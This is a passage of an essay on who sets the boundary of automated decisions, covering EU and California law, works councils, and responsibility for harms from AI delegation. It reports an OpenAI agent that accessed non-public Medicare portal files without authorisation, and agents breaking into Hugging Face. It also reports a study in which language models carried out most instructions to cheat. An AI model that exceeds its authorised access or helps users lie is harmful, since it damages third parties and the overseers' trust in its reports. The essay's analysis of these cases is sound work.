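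The section constrains authorities more than it constrains the legislature, which can always pass a special law that allows more automation. German tax offices already work under a looser rule, which lets software assess a person's tax unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. Risk-management software picks out many of the cases that officials review, although the law also requires random checks and lets officials select cases themselves. The legislature has thus delegated to software part of the decision about which cases are automated.

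#### Reserving decisions for people

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) covers work that people get through apps, such as food delivery and cleaning. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. The rule protects self-employed couriers as well as employees, and it applies even if the worker has consented to automated decisions. Staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

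Software may still assign deliveries and set the pay for each one. A platform that sent a courier almost no orders would hurt him nearly as much as one that closed his account. He could argue that this was equivalent harm, but he would have to find out what the algorithm had done. The directive helps him somewhat by requiring platforms to disclose the main factors their systems use and the relative importance of each, and to explain individual decisions.

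Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. A directive places duties on states, so a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce Article 10(5) against a platform until Germany passes its own law. For now, the courier has to rely on older rules, such as Article 22 of the GDPR.

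California's No Robo Bosses Act, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to employers in general. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

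Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for hours at a time. A reviewer who talks to her supervisor might learn that she spent those hours training new staff. But the Act also lets the reviewer corroborate the recommendation with the data that produced it, and a reviewer who looked only at the scanner records would see the same gaps and probably confirm the mistake.

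National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the Act doesn't define "primarily relies" or create a standalone right for workers to sue. The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. But once a worker has shown that an automated system contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

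| Rule | What a machine may do | Can the affected person waive the rule? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Nothing within the banned uses | No | Applies since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Decide, if a person can oversee and stop it | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Section 35a | Decide where a legal provision allows it and there is no discretion | No | In force since 2017 |
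| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Assign work and set pay, but not suspend or dismiss | No | Deadline passed, four states on time |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Recommend discipline or dismissal, subject to a human check | Only a collective agreement can | Takes effect in July 2027 |

### Sharing the choice at work

A law sets the same boundary for thousands of workplaces. Under co-determination, employees' representatives and the employer set the boundary together, so it can differ from one warehouse to the next.

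The power of workers' representatives varies a good deal. The Platform Work Directive mostly entitles them to information and a hearing, after which the platform can still go ahead with its plans. Platforms must describe their automated systems to the representatives before using them, and involve the representatives in evaluating the systems' effects at least every two years. Human Rights Watch notes that platforms must also consult the representatives before introducing a system or changing it substantially.

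German works councils, which employees elect, have a stronger right. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with members from each side and a neutral chair decides. The employer also needs the council's consent to guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, including any drawn up with the help of AI. A warehouse's council might accept shift-planning software on condition that it shows working speed only as a team average and that nobody uses its figures in a dismissal.

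A works council's right to co-determine the use of workplace technology has gaps because it depends on whether the technology lets the employer monitor staff. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court found no monitoring because the employer couldn't see what staff typed. A company could hand much of its employees' judgement to machines in this way without the council's agreement, although most workplace software keeps records that would give the council a say.

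Co-determination can include people who can't vote in national elections. A courier without German citizenship, for example, can vote for a works council if he is an employee. The directive's rules on employment status therefore affect who gets to set the boundary. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a courier's work, he must be legally presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

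However, co-determination does little for people outside the workforce. Employees at Ben's bank might negotiate over the lending software, but mainly to protect their own jobs and workload. They might even want the software to handle more refusals so that they get fewer angry phone calls.

### Collective autonomy

Some designers argue that autonomy has a collective side. In *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, Alfrink (2025) criticises the usual approaches to AI ethics for concentrating on individuals, when people's capacity to govern themselves also depends on institutions and social norms. Alfrink argues that designers should let the people affected negotiate what they expect, and should build systems that support collective autonomy. The white paper that contains the essay, *Design for Human Autonomy* (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025), also reports the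 view that recognition by others is part of autonomy, not just something that helps people develop it.

"Collective autonomy" could mean that individuals need institutions in order to govern themselves. This is hard to deny, since a courier in a union has options he wouldn't have alone. It could also mean that a group governs itself, as when warehouse staff vote on shift-planning software. But if 80 people vote for the software and 20 against, the 20 have to work under a boundary they opposed. Alfrink's principles call for negotiation but don't specify what those 20 are owed when negotiation fails.

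### People who prefer the machine

A courier whose manager dislikes him might want the algorithm to decide about his account. Article 10(5) looks paternalistic here because it gives the decision to a person even if the courier would willingly sign a request for the algorithm to make it.

If the rule existed only for the courier's own good, it would probably fail Laitinen and Sahlgren's test for overriding an adult's choice, because a rule he could waive would be less restrictive. But his waiver could affect other couriers, and a rule that limits his choice to protect theirs isn't paternalistic. If the law accepted waivers, platforms could put one in every contract, and couriers who wanted a human decision would have to sign it or find other work.

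Mill made a related point about factory hours in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He imagined workers who would all be better off with a nine-hour day at nearly the same pay. Each would still gain by working ten hours while the others worked nine, so the shorter day wouldn't last unless the law enforced it. Mill thought such a law would give effect to the workers' own judgement.

His argument assumes that the workers want the rule. Couriers might not, and a legislature shouldn't take their agreement for granted. California's solution is to let a union waive the No Robo Bosses Act in a collective agreement. The waiver must be explicit, and the agreement must set pay and working conditions and protect workers from algorithmic management. Workers who prefer the machine can then try to persuade their colleagues, but an employer can't get waivers one by one from people who are afraid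 of losing their jobs.

The courier who distrusts his manager still loses something under a mandatory rule. A platform could reduce his loss by requiring the manager to read the software's assessment and give written reasons for departing from it.

### Laws that arrive late

Legislation is slow compared with software. Negotiations over the Platform Work Directive took nearly three years, according to *Zero for 27* (2026) on the blog Thoughts of European. Member states then had two more years to implement it, which wasn't enough for most of them. Anthropic took less than nine months to turn auto mode from an option into the default on every Claude Code plan. Article 14 was finished in 2024, so it may also be out of date by the time it applies.

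A law stays useful longer if it describes the decision rather than the technology. Article 10(5) covers suspensions whether they come from a spreadsheet formula or an AI agent. California's Act depends more on the kind of system. It covers systems that issue "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover an agent that writes a ten-page report on a worker.

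The text of section 35a also covers new technology, but its rationale may not last as well. A language model can respond to the details of a hardship case in ways that the programs of 2017 could not. People who think discretion only requires attention to details might therefore want to relax the rule, while those who think a citizen is owed an official's judgement would keep it however good the model was.

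Waiting can be reasonable when lawmakers don't yet know what works. Newsom vetoed an earlier version of California's Act in 2025, arguing that the state should first see how well its forthcoming privacy rules worked (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). But in the meantime the employer usually sets the boundary at work, and a law that Germany passes next year won't help a courier who loses his account this winter.

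### Companies that shape their own rules

Companies also try to influence the laws that would restrict them. Law360 reported that business groups opposed the bill that Newsom later vetoed. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have protected independent contractors, required notice in most cases before an employer used an automated system, and covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion.

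The 2026 bill was narrower, and amendments narrowed it further. In March it covered deactivation, which is how platforms dismiss gig workers (Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, 2026). Legislators later removed deactivation from the main rules, replaced "worker" with "employee", and dropped a provision that would have let workers sue for damages (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

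None of this proves that lobbying caused the changes. Newsom's objections to the earlier bill were partly sensible. He thought it burdened businesses that used harmless tools, and that its limits on customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding good staff. Unions had influence too. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the 2026 bill, according to a California Senate press release.

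Even so, business influence is a poor reason to leave the boundary to individual contracts, because companies usually write those alone. When legislators weaken a bill, the public can at least compare the drafts and see how each member voted. Legislators can also make a weak law a minimum that others may exceed. California's Act, for example, lets cities and counties give employees stronger protection, so a city could require reviewers to look for evidence beyond the data the software used to make its recommendation.

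## Who answers when the boundary was wrong

Suppose Anna's assistant pays a forged invoice for 900 euros. The invoice seemed to come from her plumber, though with a new account number, and the assistant didn't ask her because payments of that size fell on its side of the boundary. The forger has vanished, so someone else has to bear the loss. An obvious candidate is whoever drew the boundary:

1. People should answer for harm they had the power to prevent.
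2. Whoever set the boundary could have prevented the harm by leaving the decision to a person.
3. So responsibility should follow boundary-setting authority.

This rule would give companies a reason to draw boundaries carefully, because they couldn't pass the cost of a bad one to their customers. But the second step assumes that a person would have done better, and Anna might have paid the forged invoice too. It also assumes that whoever held the power knew enough to use it well. Anna could have chosen a lower limit, but perhaps nobody told her that the assistant was bad at spotting forgeries.

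### The responsibility gap

We normally hold people responsible only for things they could control and foresee to some degree. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may meet those conditions for what a learning machine does. The manufacturer can't predict what the machine will learn after it leaves the factory, and the operator can't control how it reaches its decisions, so it would be unfair to blame either of them and there would be no point in blaming the machine.

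Criminal law has a related problem. Rotolo, in *Artificial Intelligence and New Paradigms of Human Decision Making*, points out that some legal systems punish an adult who gets a child to commit a crime, although they can't punish the child. If Mr Smith sets a robot the goal of threatening Mr Jones and leaves the method to the robot, a court can't apply the rule about children, because criminal courts may not extend offences by analogy. A court might still treat the robot as Smith's tool, as it would a threatening letter. That solution doesn't work in the cases Matthias had in mind, where nobody intended any harm.

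### Tracing responsibility back to the delegation

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge at the moment of harm, but denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility. A drunk driver who hits a child may have little control over the car by then, but we still hold her responsible because she chose to drink and drive. Similarly, people who hand a decision to a machine choose to give up control over it.

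In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Patches of sunlight and shadow delay the car's sensors. The car signals Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and the car injures the child. Porter traces the harm to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate: the developers who set the car's goals and limits, the regulators who approved it, and Jacinta, who started the journey.

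When people delegate a task to a machine, it takes a person's place with that person's authorisation. Porter therefore concludes that the machine's actions are attributable to the people who delegated the task, as if they had acted themselves. Merely starting something doesn't make a person responsible for everything that follows. Someone who organises a cricket match, for example, isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

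But a harm can be attributable to someone who isn't to blame for it. Jacinta has to answer for the child's injury, but she might have a good answer. Porter would blame the people who delegated if they were negligent, if they considered only the size and likelihood of the risk and ignored moral questions such as who would bear it, or if their purpose didn't justify imposing the risk on others.

The comparison with drunk driving makes Jacinta look worse than she is. Everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving, whereas Jacinta relied on a regulator's assurance that the car was safe. Porter's argument shows that she can't dismiss the injury as the car's doing, but not how to divide responsibility among her, the regulator and the developers, each of whom has a reason to blame the others.

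#### When nobody seems to have delegated

Porter's account works best when a user deliberately switches a machine on. If the assistant's payment limit is a default that Anna never noticed, the software company bears most of the responsibility for it, since it chose the limit expecting many customers to leave it alone. Anna would bear more if she had known about the limit and thought it too high but hadn't bothered to change it.

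If the assistant judges for itself which bills to refer to Anna, whoever decided to let it do so is responsible. A human assistant could bear some of the responsibility himself, because he could have known better. Porter thinks future machines might come to bear a little responsibility, but today's can't. Until they can, giving a machine more discretion does not reduce the responsibility of the people behind it.

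A statute changes who is responsible only if it takes away someone's choice. A law that permits automatic payments up to 1,000 euros leaves the bank free to set a lower limit, so the bank can't excuse a careless limit by saying it was legal. If the law forbade lower limits, the legislators would have to defend the rule instead. They would answer mostly to voters, though, and voting them out wouldn't repay someone who had lost 900 euros.

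### Taking the blame without having had control

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

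In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted the operator behind the wheel only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to take over. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

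The operator was partly to blame, since US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the drive. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had put her alone in a car where she rarely had to intervene. It was fair to hold her responsible for watching a video, but not to treat that as the whole explanation.

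#### Laws that create crumple zones

Governments can create the same problem by requiring a human to oversee an algorithm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, others required that officials keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

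Green found that all three approaches expect people to do something they mostly do badly. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often rejected an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. They also tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score.

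Green argues that an oversight rule that doesn't work can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe. It also moves accountability from the agency's leaders, who chose the algorithm and designed the work around it, to front-line staff with little power over either. Green therefore proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it publish its reasons, with evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval. This would place responsibility on the people who decide what to delegate. Before relying on a caseworker with five minutes per file as its only safeguard, for example, an agency would have to show that five minutes are enough.

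### Can reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Blaming a reviewer is fairer if a careful person in her position could have caught the error. Green cites one encouraging case in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Newer experiments help explain when people manage this.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong figures, presumably because agreeing was less work. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked automation. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

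One reason to hold reviewers responsible is to make them more careful. If bonuses don't do this, blame may not either, although a reviewer who could lose her job has more at stake than a participant who could lose a small bonus. An employer would probably gain more by making the machine's answer as easy to reject as to accept.

Professionals don't necessarily do better. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they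 had.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, since they could still override its advice to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. A bank employee's check of Ben's loan refusal should therefore give him little reassurance, unless the bank also told its staff when to override the software and accepted the consequences when they did.

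Software can also help reviewers do their work better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether creditors' claims met the legal requirements in cases where the debtor hadn't responded in court. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents were about 5 percentage points more accurate and took over 25 per cent less time. They made 62 per cent fewer errors when checking one of the debt balances. They were reviewing creditors' paperwork rather than a machine's decisions, but the result suggests that people review better when they are pointed to the relevant evidence.

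Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on such tasks or on theory, which reveal little about oversight in real workplaces. Even an excellent reviewer can review only the cases sent to her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, emphasises that the rule for sending cases to reviewers is part of human oversight. Whoever wrote that rule can answer for Ben's application, even though a reviewer who never saw it can't.

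*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reasonable test of whether an overseer could do her job. She must know that she may override the system, have practised on cases where it was wrong, and have the relevant information when she decides. Overriding also must not harm her career, for instance by lowering the number of cases she completes. If an employer provides all this and she still approves an obvious mistake, she deserves some of the blame. If it doesn't, her approval is mainly evidence that the employer wanted her to take the blame.

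### Getting a machine to cheat

People can also use a machine to avoid feeling responsible. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people reported ten die rolls for money. A reported one paid 1 cent, a six paid 6 cents, and participants could lie. The researchers randomly assigned them either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

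| How the participant reported | What she had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Without a machine | Enter each roll | 95% |
| By rules | Tell the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By examples | Choose one of three sets of data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By a goal | Turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People arranged for lies more often the less explicitly they had to ask for them. In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly the same.

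The 15 per cent figure needs some care because it counts as honest only those participants who turned the seven-position dial all the way to accuracy. Someone who left it near the middle may not have thought of herself as ordering a lie. But this also makes such a dial dangerous, because it produces false reports without anyone having to decide on them. Honesty fell by 20 points even when people had to write out exact rules, which left no room for misunderstanding.

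Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI assistants. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. But machines carried out about 95 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible in this task, and about 60 per cent in a similar experiment on tax evasion. Human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent, even though they earned more by complying.

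The language models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport the rolls reduced cheating, especially when the ban came at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness worked less well.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where group members contribute money to avoid a shared loss. People may have different motives when choosing a strategy for a whole game in advance than when lying about a die roll.

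If people had to answer only for what they explicitly ordered, they would have a reason to keep their instructions vague. Suppose Anna, a landlord, tells her AI assistant to claim as much of Ben's deposit as possible, and it charges him for a scratch that was there when he moved in. She never told it to overcharge him, but she chose a goal that made overcharging likely. A human assistant might have refused or asked whether she was sure. If her software does neither, she has more reason to check the claims it makes in her name.

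### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal training and testing environment was researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model had trouble finding the figures and took steps that nobody had authorised. On 18 June, it opened non-public files in a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' medical records.

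OpenAI didn't notice the breach for weeks. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company discovered it in August, while reviewing training incidents after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

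On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon accepted that the breach should not have happened and that OpenAI should have reported it much sooner, but said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they looked for technical contacts instead of contacting ministers.

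Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, even with incomplete information, and search its records back to November 2025 for other breaches. The company now monitors models in real time during training, which allowed it to report another intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

He accepted less on other points. He described the breach as accidental and, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible advice, but a website's weak protection doesn't reduce OpenAI's responsibility for the breach. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the company had broken Australian law.

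On Porter's account, this case leaves no responsibility gap. OpenAI built the model, gave it the task and decided what it could reach on the internet. There was no operator to blame, and no customer who had chosen the wrong setting. OpenAI's staff may not have foreseen this breach, but they chose to run the model where it could cause one. Whether they were also negligent depends on how well they had contained the model and what they already knew about its behaviour.

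The delay matters as much as the breach. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the access if OpenAI hadn't reported it. When only one party has the records, nobody else knows to demand an explanation. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would support one. This is a good use of law, because when reporting is voluntary, a company that reports its failures looks worse than a competitor that stays silent.

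### One wrong payment under four arrangements

Different people may be responsible for preventing the loss from the forged plumber's invoice, explaining it and paying for it. In three versions of the story, the assistant may pay anything under 1,000 euros without asking. Anna chose this limit in the first version, the software company set it as a default she never saw in the second, and a statute imposed it on everyone in the third. In a fourth version, there is no limit, and the assistant decided for itself that the invoice didn't need her attention. The last column of the table shows who should pay according to the arguments so far, which isn't always who would pay under current law.

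| Who drew the boundary | Who could have prevented the payment | Who must explain it | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna, with a lower limit | Anna for the limit, the company for missing the forgery | Anna, unless the company had overstated what the software could do |
| The software company, by default | The company, with a lower default or a clear choice | The company | The company |
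| The assistant | The company, with better testing or a fixed limit | The company, from its records | The company, unless Anna had ignored a specific warning |
| A statute | The legislature, with a lower limit | Legislators for the limit, the company for missing the forgery | Whoever the statute names, such as a compensation fund |

Anna pays in the first case because she knew the risk and chose it for her own convenience. She still can't explain why the assistant mistook the forgery for a real invoice, because only the company can examine how the assistant works. So authority over the boundary doesn't settle who owes the explanation, or fully settle who could have prevented the loss. In all four cases, the bank might have stopped the payment by noticing that the account didn't belong to the plumber.

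Current law may protect Anna less. Under EU payment rules, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. But a payment usually counts as authorised if the customer consented in the way agreed with the bank. If Anna's contract lets the assistant order payments, the bank could argue that she authorised all of them, including those made under a default she had never seen. She might then have to bear the loss or seek compensation from the software company under her contract.

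#### What the new product liability rules add

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless.

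Anna can't recover her 900 euros under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. If the assistant wrongly cancelled her heating contract in January and the pipes froze and burst, she could claim for the damage to her house. She would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court could order the company to disclose evidence, and could presume the defect if the technology made it excessively difficult for her to prove.

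This closes much of the gap that Matthias described, because it no longer matters whether the manufacturer could control or predict what the software did. A manufacturer also can't escape liability for a defect that appeared after the sale if software or updates under its control caused the defect.

Some of the gap remains, however. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. It also isn't liable if the defect resulted from following a legal requirement. If a statute had forced the company to let the assistant cancel contracts without asking, Anna might have no claim against the company for her burst pipes. Legislators who impose a boundary on everyone should therefore also decide who compensates the people it harms.

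Ben needs simpler protection. If the assistant wrongly takes 300 euros from his deposit, he shouldn't have to find out whether the limit on what it could decide came from Anna, a default setting or the software. Anna holds his deposit and chose to use the assistant, so she should repay him first and then try to recover the money from the company or the bank.
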